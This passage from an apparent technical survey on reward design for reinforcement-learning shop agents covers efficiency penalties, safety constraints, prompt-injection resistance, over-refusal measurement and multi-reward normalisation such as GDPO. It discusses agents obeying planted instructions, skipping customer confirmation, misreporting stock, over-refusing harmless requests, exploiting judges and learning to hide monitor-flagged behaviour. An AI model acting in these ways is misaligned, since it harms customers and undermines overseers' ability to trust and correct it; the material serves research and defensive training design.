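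The designer can avoid part of this by deriving the budget from rollouts that follow the shop's rules, as Han and colleagues did when they counted the messages of human agents. The count can also exclude one confirmation for each change to the database, but only one, or the agent could keep asking without penalty. Even then, the agent earns no reward for asking. For tool calls, exact repeats are the safest to penalize first, because they are rarely useful as checks unless something, such as the stock, may have changed since the last call.

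### Penalties on tokens

There is less evidence on token penalties for agents. Yuan and colleagues give rollouts of up to 12,288 tokens the full reward for length and reduce that reward to 0 at twice as many tokens. Rollouts grew longer and then shorter during training. However, no published run removes only the length reward, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

A token penalty may also be unnecessary where tool calls cause most of the text. CARE-PO uses no token penalty, yet its low-effort agent with 9 billion parameters wrote 45% fewer tokens and processed 67% less context than before training. If an agent still writes too much, a generous limit is safer than a penalty on every token, because the agent may find it easiest to drop the text in which it compares two keyboards or tells the customer the price difference. The limit should cover only what the agent writes. Otherwise, it penalizes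 the agent for long tool results, whose length the agent can't control, and the agent may avoid the tools that return the most information.

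## Rewarding safe behaviour

A shop that wants its agent to ask for confirmation has to reward that directly, because the outcome and efficiency rewards don't. The same goes for avoiding other harm during a task, such as revealing one customer's address to another, obeying an instruction planted in a product review, taking an irreversible step, or claiming to have checked something it never looked up. The order record may still match the target in all of these cases.

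### Refusing a request and keeping within limits

An agent should refuse a request that is harmful in itself, such as a customer asking for someone else's parcel to be sent to a new address. Far more often the request is legitimate, and the agent should fulfil it without breaking any rules. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this difference matters for attacks. If the user is the attacker, the agent only has to refuse. If the attacker has planted an instruction in a web page, the agent must ignore it and still use the rest of the page to finish the user's task. Stopping as soon as it notices the attack would protect the user but leave the task unfinished.

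The two cases therefore need different rewards. For a harmful request, a refusal can earn full reward. For a legitimate task with a planted instruction, the reinforcement learning baseline in *PIPETTE* uses

$$r = u\,(1-h)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $h$ is 1 if it carries out the planted one. Both are otherwise 0, so a refusal earns nothing.

Either reward can make the agent too cautious, and the tests for this also differ. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, shows up on questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers. Excess caution about planted instructions shows up on ordinary tasks without an attack and on tasks where a tool gives the agent genuine guidance. An agent that ignores every instruction in a tool result would fail the second kind. The training method in *RAISED* (2026) includes such guidance.

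A safety score without such a test is hard to interpret. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models play a family doctor who must refer some patients to a specialist and treat the others. Claude Opus 4.7 made the most accurate diagnoses but missed 67% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40%, but it referred 72% of the patients it should have treated itself.

### What to check and how to score it

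A designer can score safety for the whole rollout or for single actions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives each rollout separate scores for safety and helpfulness, which keeps a successful result from hiding a violation. Scoring single actions also identifies where the violation happened, which in rollout B was the exchange call. Concentrating credit did harm in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but a penalty on one turn still leaves the lookups their credit for the result.

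Many rules need both a program and a judge. A program can check the log for a customer message between the agent's proposal and the exchange call, but a judge has to decide whether a reply like "fine, but is there a quieter one?" counts as a yes.

The designer also has to decide how heavily to penalize a violation. The table shows the GRPO advantages of the four keyboard rollouts when a check detects the missing confirmation in B.

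| Treatment of B | A | B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety reward | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 |
| Reward set to 0 (a veto) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | +1.61 | −1.15 | −0.23 |

With a penalty of 0.2, the update still makes the unconfirmed exchange more likely. In this group, B's reward falls below the average only if the penalty exceeds 2/3. A veto gives B the same reward as C and D, which left the order alone. If the shop considers an unauthorised exchange worse than no exchange, it needs a penalty larger than the reward for success.

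### A fixed penalty is a price

Suppose an unsafe shortcut raises the chance of success by $g$, the check catches it with probability $q$, and the penalty is $c$. With a success worth 1, the shortcut raises the agent's expected reward whenever

$$g > q\,c$$

In the earlier example, skipping the question raised the chance of success from 70% to 80%, so $g$ is 0.1. If the check catches 40% of unconfirmed exchanges, a penalty of 0.2 reduces the average reward for skipping by 0.08. This is less than $g$, so the agent still gains by skipping. A penalty of 0.3 reduces it by 0.12, so the agent does better to ask.

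Checks also produce false positives. If the check flags a properly confirmed exchange with probability $f$, the extra expected penalty for taking the shortcut falls to $(q-f)\,c$. With $f$ = 15% and a penalty of 0.3, the expected penalty is only 0.075 higher for an unconfirmed exchange than for a confirmed one, so the shortcut again has the higher expected reward. The designer could choose a much larger penalty, but an agent that follows the rules would then also lose more to false positives. A confirmed exchange has an expected reward of $0.7 - 0.15\,c$, which is negative once $c$ exceeds about 4.7, and the agent then does best by never exchanging anything. The penalty therefore has to lie between 0.4 and about 4.7 in this example, and that range shifts whenever the agent's success rate or the accuracy of the check changes.

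The gain from a shortcut also varies by task. With customers who often change their minds, skipping the question might raise success by 30 points, and the lower bound would be 1.2. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to fixed penalties in medicine, where an agent can accept safety violations if the reward for accuracy is large enough.

### Setting a limit instead

The designer may find it easier to say how often a violation is acceptable than what it should cost. The task is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

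$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected task reward, $J_C$ is the expected harm, and $d$ is the limit. If a rollout's cost is 1 when it breaks the rule and 0 when it doesn't, $d$ is simply the largest acceptable share of violations.

To solve this with ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer adds a variable $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and forms

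$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The policy tries to make $L$ large while $\lambda$ is adjusted to make it small. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ can push $L$ down indefinitely, so the policy can only do well by respecting the limit. For any given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, and the agent simply trains on the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. After each round, the algorithm compares the measured violations with the limit and updates

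$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier is therefore a penalty that rises while violations are too frequent and falls when they are rarer than the limit.

As a numerical example, suppose that skipping the question raises the chance of success by 0 to 20 percentage points, distributed uniformly across customers. The check is perfect, the limit is 5%, and $\eta$ is 0.1. Between updates, the agent learns to skip the question exactly when the gain exceeds $\lambda$.

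| Round | Multiplier | Exchanges without confirmation | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 52.5% | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 28.8% | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.166 | 16.9% | 0.178 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 10.9% | 0.184 |
| 6 | 0.184 | 8.0% | 0.187 |

The multiplier settles at 0.19. A fixed penalty of 0.19 would have produced the same agent, but the designer would have had to guess that number. If the agent later found ways to gain up to 40 points by skipping the question, the fixed penalty would allow violations in more than half of all exchanges, while the multiplier would rise to 0.38 and bring violations back to 5%.

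The limit also has weaknesses. It applies to the average, so the remaining violations fall on the customers with whom the shortcut earns the most reward. It also counts only measured violations, so if the check catches half of them, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. A limit of 0 doesn't work well either, because a single false positive raises the multiplier and nothing ever lowers it. Where harm varies in severity, an average can hide a rare disaster. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) mentions objectives that focus on the worst outcomes instead.

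*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting, and that the method does not replace a hard safety filter. Violations during training harm nobody in a simulated shop. Once the agent is trained, a shop that tolerates no unconfirmed exchanges should have the exchange tool reject them.

### Evidence for constraints

Before tool-using agents existed, researchers tried to penalise side effects, meaning any change to the environment that the task did not require. Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023 for chatbots, trains a cost model on people's judgements of which of two answers is less safe, and keeps the average cost below a threshold. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that this requires training three models, and that Safe RLHF limits the average cost because limiting the cost of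 every answer was too hard. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the Safe RLHF objective as a standard test.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined the multiplier with GRPO, normalising reward and cost separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan drives, with limits of 1% each on collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction. On real scenes, its overall driving score rose from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.774. When any violation instead set the whole reward to 0, the score fell to 0.612. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the learning signal from every rollout with a violation. The constrained model still didn't meet its limits. It stayed on the road in 92.8% of scenes, up from 78.9% but short of the 99% target. It also made less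 progress along the route than before.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar method to robots. For agents that hold a conversation and order tests, the best evidence comes from the simulated family doctor. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO and with the constrained version.

| Training | Correct diagnoses | Necessary referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
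| None | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The constrained version was better on all three measures, but its advantage in missed referrals was three patients out of 201, which could easily be chance. Missing 82% of necessary referrals is also far from safe. The multiplier was capped at 6 to keep training stable, and once it reaches that cap it acts as a fixed penalty again. A constraint also can't teach an agent to recognise dangerous cases if the agent rarely recognises them in its rollouts.

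### SafeSearch: scoring answers and queries

A search tool can make a model less safe. Asked how to track someone's location without their consent, a model may refuse, but a search agent may look up court cases and summarise the methods they describe. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, trained agents on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests. An ordinary question earns 1 for the right answer, with a small penalty for bad format. For a harmful request, a correctly formatted rollout earns

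$$r = 0.5\,\Big[s + 0.01\sum_{t=1}^{n} 0.9^{\,t-1}\,v(q_t)\Big]$$

where $s$ scores the final answer, $v(q_t)$ scores search query $q_t$, and $n$ is the number of queries, up to 3. A judge sets $s$ to −1.5 for an unsafe answer. A safe answer gets 1 to 4 points for helpfulness, so explaining the law or suggesting a safer alternative earns more than a bare refusal. A safe query scores +1 and an unsafe one −3.5.

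The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. StrongREJECT contains plain harmful requests, and WildTeaming contains disguised ones, for example requests framed as role-play. Helpfulness is the average score of the safe answers on StrongREJECT.

| Agent | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildTeaming | Helpfulness | Correct answers, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
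| Before training | 27.3% | 83.9% | 2.19 | 28.1% |
| Trained on ordinary questions only | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.24 | 38.3% |
| SafeSearch | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.65 | 39.8% |
| SafeSearch without query scores | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.36 | 37.7% |
| SafeSearch without helpfulness scores | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.70 | 38.5% |

SafeSearch almost eliminated the larger model's harmful answers without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model improved much less and still gave harmful answers to 49% of the WildTeaming requests. Blocking unsafe queries without safety training reduced the larger model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%.

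The query scores have a surprisingly large effect given how little they change the reward. With these weights, three unsafe queries reduce the reward by less than 0.05, while giving an unsafe answer instead of a helpful one reduces it by more than 1. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because every positive weight that Zhan and colleagues tried did better than a weight of 0. The timing may matter, since the score arrives at the end of each query and PPO can credit it at that point.

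The evaluation has two gaps. The same judge model scored the answers in training and in the tests, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. The tests also included no harmless requests that sound harmful. The trained agent searched on only 5% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 69% for the agent trained only on ordinary questions, and it may have become just as reluctant to search when a worried parent asks about stalking.

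### Act or refuse: comparing whole rollouts

The reward in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, which covers format and length as well as safety, is meant for agents that can do damage with their tools. The agent can write an explicit safety check before any action, and it has a refusal tool that ends the rollout. The safety points come from pairwise comparisons. A judge reads two of the four rollouts at a time and picks the safer and more appropriate one, and rollout $i$ receives

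$$r_i = \sum_{j\neq i} P(i,j)$$

where $P(i,j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers $i$ to $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. If the judge prefers A to the other three keyboard rollouts, considers C and D equal and likes B least, then A gets 3 points, C and D get 1.5 each, and B gets 0.

The comparison can separate an early refusal from a late abort even when neither causes visible damage. Its drawback is that the points always add up to 6, so the least bad rollout can still get 3 points when all four break a rule.

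Training used about 2,000 simulated tasks, some harmful and some harmless. The tests came from other benchmarks.

| Share of tasks, before → after training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Planted instructions in tool results obeyed | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
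| Ordinary tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

The same reward affected the models differently. Qwen2.5 became safer and slightly less useful. Phi-4, which had refused almost half of the harmless tasks, became far more useful but easier to attack. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* presents this as an adjustment to each model's main weakness, but an organization already using Phi-4 would still end up with a less secure model.

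Qwen3's large gain in completed tasks probably has little to do with safety. The model had been reasoning in endless loops, and its turns shrank from over 1,000 tokens to about 260, a change the length penalty encourages. It wrote an explicit safety check on only 0.1% of its turns.

When a judge scored each rollout on its own instead of comparing pairs, Qwen2.5 refused only 79% of harmful tasks and obeyed 44% of the planted instructions, a larger share than before training. Each variant seems to have been trained only once, but the pairwise version was better on nearly every measure.

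### Separate rewards for safety and compliance

A reward for safe answers alone can't discourage over-refusal, because a refusal is always safe. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, therefore reward compliance separately. Their models answer single requests but can use a tool to look up safety rules. The reward is

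$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

A safe answer, including a refusal, earns $R_s = 1.5$ on a harmful request but 0.5 on a harmless request that sounds sensitive. Complying with the harmless request earns a further $R_c = 1$. The penalty $P_r$ is 0.4 for each faulty lookup. $P_f$ penalises bad format, and $P_h$ sets the reward to 0 if the model's output describes a rule lookup that never happened.

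The 4-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 66% of harmful requests before any training, 96% after imitating demonstrations and 99% after reinforcement learning. Its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 6% to 16% after imitating demonstrations and returned to 6% after reinforcement learning.

That return to 6% depends on one of the five over-refusal tests, OR-Bench, where refusals fell from 20% before training to 6% after. The harmless training requests came from the same collection. On the other four tests, the average refusal rate rose from 2.6% to 6.0%, so the model became more cautious with unfamiliar requests. A model from the same family as the training judge graded the tests.

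The algorithm includes a correction that stops the model from looking up rules too often, but ordinary GRPO with the same reward did about equally well on safety and over-refusal. The correction mainly preserved reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy, a penalty of 0.1 for each lookup on sensitive requests, but within 50 training steps the model stopped looking up rules for them altogether.

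### Resisting planted instructions

An agent can resist planted instructions if it has learned whose instructions take priority. OpenAI ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between these levels. A high-priority message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and an attacking model writes a lower-priority message to make GPT-5-Mini break it. The attacker tests its messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them, so the attacks get harder as training continues. A short program then checks whether the answer followed the rule. The researchers chose only rules that a program can check because they considered LLM judges too easy to exploit.

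The training carried over to agents. On an internal test with planted instructions, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, though it rose only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark. Paid human attackers, who could refine their attempts, succeeded on 12% of their tasks, down from 36%, and on 7% when a second model monitored the answers.

Some training tasks only look like conflicts. In one, the system message gives a password and states that it isn't confidential, so refusing to repeat it earns a reward of 0. Leaving these tasks out raised the average robustness score from 0.941 to 0.957 and the safety score from 0.957 to 0.974, but lowered helpfulness from 0.773 to 0.613, so choosing by safety alone would have favoured the less helpful model.

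The variety of attacks used in training matters more than how often they succeed. He et al. trained two Qwen3-4B agents with the reward $u(1-h)$, each against a different attack generator. One generator broke 69% of the training tasks and the other 33%. Under the strongest of three new attacks, the agent trained against the more successful generator obeyed 47.5% of planted instructions and the other agent 27.5%, a gap of eight tasks out of 40. He et al. suspect that the generators reworded a few tricks, and they give their own generator extra reward for successful attacks that known tricks don't explain.

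The same training made agents worse at ordinary tasks. When there was no attack, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of tasks before training and 26 to 30% afterwards. One possible reason is that the reward is 0 both when the agent obeys the attacker and when it gives up, so it doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. He et al. add a training signal for individual tokens. They report that their agents obeyed at most 10% of planted instructions under attacks that adapt to the agent, and completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before.

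*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* also reports that reinforcement learning on checkable conflicts between instructions reduced attack success by up to 20 percentage points. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that training on instruction priority reduces the risk without removing it, because the model still reads trusted and untrusted text in the same context. A shop should therefore also restrict what its agent can do after reading untrusted text such as a product review.

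### Rewarding honest reports

In rollout C, the agent tells the customer that the shop stocks no clicky keyboard. The log contains the agent's searches and their results, so a checker can compare the statement with them. The factor $P_h$ in the reward from Wang and colleagues is a simple version of this check.

It is harder to get an agent to admit a violation that the check might miss. Suppose the agent has skipped the confirmation, the penalty is 0.3, and the check catches 40% of such cases. If an admission always leads to the penalty, the agent loses 0.3 by admitting the violation and 0.12 on average by staying silent. Silence stops being the better choice only if the agent loses at least another 0.45 when the check catches a false report.

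The designer can avoid this by scoring the report separately and never lowering the task reward because of an admission. Any penalty for a false report then makes honesty the better choice, while the independent check still discourages the violation. OpenAI has tried this separation under the name "confessions". The scoring must also treat invented faults as false, or the agent could earn the honesty reward by confessing to everything.

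Penalising an agent for behaviour that a monitor flags can also teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of the reward and use them only for evaluation.

### Where to put safety training

Limits on legitimate tasks don't need a separate training stage, because the shop can check every ordinary exchange for a confirmation and score that along with the result. Harmful requests and planted instructions are rare in ordinary tasks, so the designer has to add them, either in a separate stage or among the ordinary tasks.

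Zhan and colleagues mixed harmful requests into task training because earlier work had found that safety training after task training makes a model less useful, a loss known as the safety tax. About one in seven of their training examples was a harmful request, and accuracy on ordinary questions held up. They didn't train a two-stage version for comparison, so their results don't show that mixing was why accuracy held up.

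Separate stages led to small but noticeable drops in general performance. The training in *Adaptive Safe Context Learning* lowered the three models' average scores on five reasoning benchmarks by 1 to 2.5 points, compared with the untrained models with the same lookup tool. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini a separate stage but mixed in some tasks on tool use and writing. Its science and mathematics scores didn't fall, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary conversations dropped from 71% to 66%.

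Task training after a safety stage carries the opposite risk. In the SafeSearch experiments, training on ordinary questions with PPO made harmful answers more common. With GRPO, however, the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 27% to 20%, so the increase isn't inevitable. A designer who trains in stages should keep some safety tasks in the last stage and repeat the tests for harm and excess caution after each one.

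## Combining the rewards

If a shop wants its exchanges to be correct, confirmed, quick and well formed, each rollout gets four scores. The training algorithm needs a single advantage, so the designer has to decide how to weigh the scores against each other.

### Scoring rollouts A to D together

Suppose a rollout earns one point for a correct exchange, one for breaking no safety rule, one for making at most 8 calls and one for using a valid format. The simplest method is to add the points and compare the sums with GRPO.

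| Rollout | Success | Safety | At most 8 calls | Valid format | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | +0.58 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.58 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.73 |

The sums have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so A, B and C get (3 − 2.5)/0.87 = +0.58 and D gets (1 − 2.5)/0.87 = −1.73. A loses its point for extra calls, B for the missing confirmation and C for not exchanging the keyboard, and the sum gives these faults equal weight. The update makes all three rollouts more likely, including C, which contains a false statement about the stock.

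The algorithm can also compute an advantage for each reward separately and then add the advantages. The safety scores, for instance, are 1, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so B gets a safety advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. The totals below come from unrounded values.

| Rollout | Success | Safety | Calls | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.58 | −1 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
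| B | +1 | −1.73 | +1 | +0.58 | +0.85 |
| C | −1 | +0.58 | +1 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| D | −1 | +0.58 | −1 | −1.73 | −3.15 |

B now falls slightly behind because it is the only rollout with a violation, and rarer faults count for more. But A still ties with C. Half of the group succeeds and half stays within 8 calls, so the two rewards carry equal weight and C's low call count exactly offsets its failure.

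A third scheme gives a reward of 1 for a safe success, −1 for any violation and 0 for everything else. The rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, −1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41 for A, −1.41 for B and 0 for C and D. This is the first scheme in which only A, the rollout the shop wants, has a positive advantage.

But it discards a lot of information. A confirmed exchange gets the same reward whether it took 6 calls or 30, and D's malformed call isn't penalised. B found the right keyboard, but its lookups get the same advantage, −1.41, as its unauthorised exchange. Groups in which every rollout fails safely provide no training signal. If a group contains one violation and three rollouts like C, those three each get an advantage of +0.58, and the update encourages the agent to tell customers that the shop doesn't stock the keyboard.

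A designer who wants to keep the smaller rewards can give safety more weight than all the others combined. With weights of 1.5 for safety, 1 for success and 0.1 each for calls and format, a rollout with a violation scores at most 1.2, while a safe one scores at least 1.5. A to D then score 2.6, 1.2, 1.7 and 1.5, and their advantages are +1.63, −1.05, −0.10 and −0.48. The order is right, and C still ranks slightly above D. If all four rollouts fail safely, though, only the two small rewards can differ, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to full-size advantages again.

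### Normalising each reward separately

The second scheme is the core of an algorithm that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed for training with several rewards. The name stands for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. For reward $k$ and rollout $j$, it computes

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

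where the mean and standard deviation cover the group and $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$. A last step subtracts the mean of $A$ over the whole training batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with summing rewards using two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one rollout earns 0 in total, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns 1 or 2, although meeting both goals is better than meeting one. GDPO gives it an advantage of 0.71 for a total of 1 and 1.41 for a total of 2. (These figures are lower than the formula used for A to D would give, because the paper computes the standard deviation with $G-1$.) *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for rewards with any values, a rollout gets the same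 GRPO advantage from any two combinations of rewards with the same sum if the other rollouts in the group stay fixed.

GDPO does not remove every tie. If two rollouts meet only the first goal and a third meets only the second, GDPO with equal weights gives all three an advantage of 0. The first two each get 0.58 − 0.58, and the third gets −1.15 + 1.15. Liu and colleagues give this case as a further example, but state that GDPO gives the rollouts non-zero advantages.

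Within a group, GDPO still computes a weighted sum of the rewards, with each weight divided by that reward's standard deviation. A reward that one rollout in 16 misses counts about twice as much as one that half of them miss. This is useful for rare safety violations, since the only rollout of 16 with a violation gets −3.87 for safety. But the only rollout with a harmless typo also gets −3.87 for format, unless the designer gives format a small weight.

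Small weights are more reliable under GDPO than under GRPO because GDPO applies them after normalising. In a group of four failures, two with valid format, a format weight of 0.1 gives advantages of ±0.1 under GDPO and ±1 under GRPO. The batch step would enlarge GDPO's advantages only if nearly all groups in the batch were like this one.

Separate normalisation also helps when rewards have different scales. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics without correct answers. They instead used one reward for how many other attempts gave the same answer and another for the model's confidence in its own text. When they added the two before normalising, the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the update as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell. Normalising separately helped, but training still degenerated around step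 240 unless they also added a penalty.

### What GDPO achieved

In their tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small models on 4,000 examples with known correct calls. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives accuracy and the share of correctly formatted outputs on BFCL, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | 1.5 billion, accuracy | 1.5 billion, format | 3 billion, accuracy | 3 billion, format |
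|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved accuracy by 2.6 and 1.7 points over GRPO. The gains are modest, but the repeated runs make them more credible than most. They are weak evidence about long tasks, because each training rollout was a single response and no version reached 5% on the multi-turn part of the benchmark.

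The 0% is the most surprising result, because leaving out the division is a common way to keep small rewards from having too much effect. The likely reason is that the format reward is much smaller than the correctness reward. When the calls in a group are equally good, the division gives the format reward full effect, and GRPO seems to have taught format this way. Without the division, the correctness reward dominated. Leaving it out is therefore risky while the agent still has to learn something from a small reward, and safer afterward.

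The second experiment gave 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 1 point for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer answers over the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models and five sets of problems. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently does better holds for length but not for accuracy. GDPO's largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training, the model solved 29.8%. Training did not make any of the models more accurate on AIME, presumably because hard problems need long answers.

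A third experiment, on programming, shows that the choice of rewards can matter more than how they are combined. With rewards for passed tests and length, the model trained with GDPO wrote code with runtime or compilation errors on 13.2% of attempts at the CodeContests problems, compared with 14.1% for GRPO. Adding a reward for error-free code cut these rates to 2.5% for GDPO and 3.9% for GRPO.

### Why smaller weights may change nothing

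In the mathematics runs, the models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. Models learn to give short answers much more easily than correct ones. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

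Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and cutting an answer to 4,000 tokens earns the length reward but lowers its chance of being right from 60% to 30%. Cutting the answer lowers the average correctness reward by 0.3 points, so it increases the total reward whenever the length reward's weight is above 0.3. Weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 therefore all lead to the same behaviour. The designer would have to know this threshold in advance, and it differs from problem to problem.

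It works better here to gate the length reward, so that the agent gets it only if the answer is also right. With a weight of $w$, a long answer in the example earns 0.6 on average and a short one earns $0.3\,(1+w)$, so the short answer earns more only if $w$ is above 1. On an easy problem where the short answer is right almost as often as the long one, even a small weight is enough. The gate therefore encourages brevity mostly on problems where it barely reduces accuracy.

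The results for the 7-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. The last column averages the accuracy on all five sets of problems.

| Training | AIME, correct | AIME, over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO with gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

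The gate improved average accuracy only when combined with GDPO, and it allowed far more overlong answers on hard problems. The differences between the rows are uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems a year and the paper reports repeated runs only for tool calling. With the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers, which makes the weight easier to tune.

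A gate can also set both a lower and an upper limit. Ye and colleagues, who train models to describe images, give the reward for good language only if the description is neither much shorter nor much longer than a reference. In the shop, an efficiency reward could similarly require at least one catalogue search, so that the agent can't earn it by avoiding its tools.

### Six ways to combine rewards

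Weighted sums and gates are two of six common methods. A designer can use several of them in one reward.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it loses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Every reward has some influence | Good scores elsewhere can make up for a serious fault | Goals the designer is willing to trade, such as calls against tokens |
| Product | A 0 on one factor makes the whole reward 0 | Any signal about which factor failed; negative scores reverse its meaning | Several conditions that are all necessary and that the agent often meets |
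| Gating | The agent can't collect the easy reward while failing at the hard goal | The easy reward teaches nothing until the agent meets the condition | Efficiency, once success is fairly common |
| Strict priority | In a single rollout, lower goals never outweigh a higher one | Lower goals have little influence, and doing nothing may score well | A clear ranking of goals and accurate checks |
| Constraint | Average violations stay near a chosen limit if training converges and the check is accurate | Single rollouts can still break the rule | The acceptable rate of violations is known, but not their price |
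| Separate data for each reward | The rewards don't compete within a group | The agent gets no practice at meeting both goals in one task | Goals that belong to different requests |

The original τ-bench score is the product of two pass/fail checks. A product of graded factors may need an extra condition, such as the one in CARE-PO that keeps the reward for every failure below the reward for any success.

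A designer can implement strict priority with weights that each exceed the sum of all lower ones, such as 8 for safety, 4 for success, 2 for format and 1 for few calls. A to D then earn 14, 7, 11 and 8, which is the intended order. But the mean is 10, so C gets an advantage of +0.37 even though it fails the task, because it is safe, correctly formatted and uses few calls. The weights of 1.5, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 also rank every safety violation last, and they leave C slightly below average. The safety weight should therefore exceed the others combined, but not by much.

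A constraint avoids setting that weight by hand, because the Lagrange multiplier adjusts it during training.

Separate data suits harmful requests, which SafeSearch scores by a different rule from ordinary questions. It also suits tasks that no program can check. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot, extends training to open-ended tasks by combining verifiable rewards with a rubric that the model uses to judge its own outputs. Separate data doesn't suit the customer's confirmation, which is part of the same task as the exchange. If the agent learned to ask only in special safety tasks, training on ordinary exchanges would still reward it for not asking.

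For the keyboard exchange, a reasonable combination is to reward success only if the agent had permission, score a violation below a safe failure, and give a small efficiency bonus only for safe successes. While the agent still makes many format errors, the format reward should not depend on success, so that the agent can learn the syntax from failed rollouts too.

### Changing the weights during training

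An agent first has to learn to use its tools, but the rewards that help it learn this can hinder it afterwards. Many designers therefore start with a larger format or tool-use reward and shift the weight towards efficiency later.

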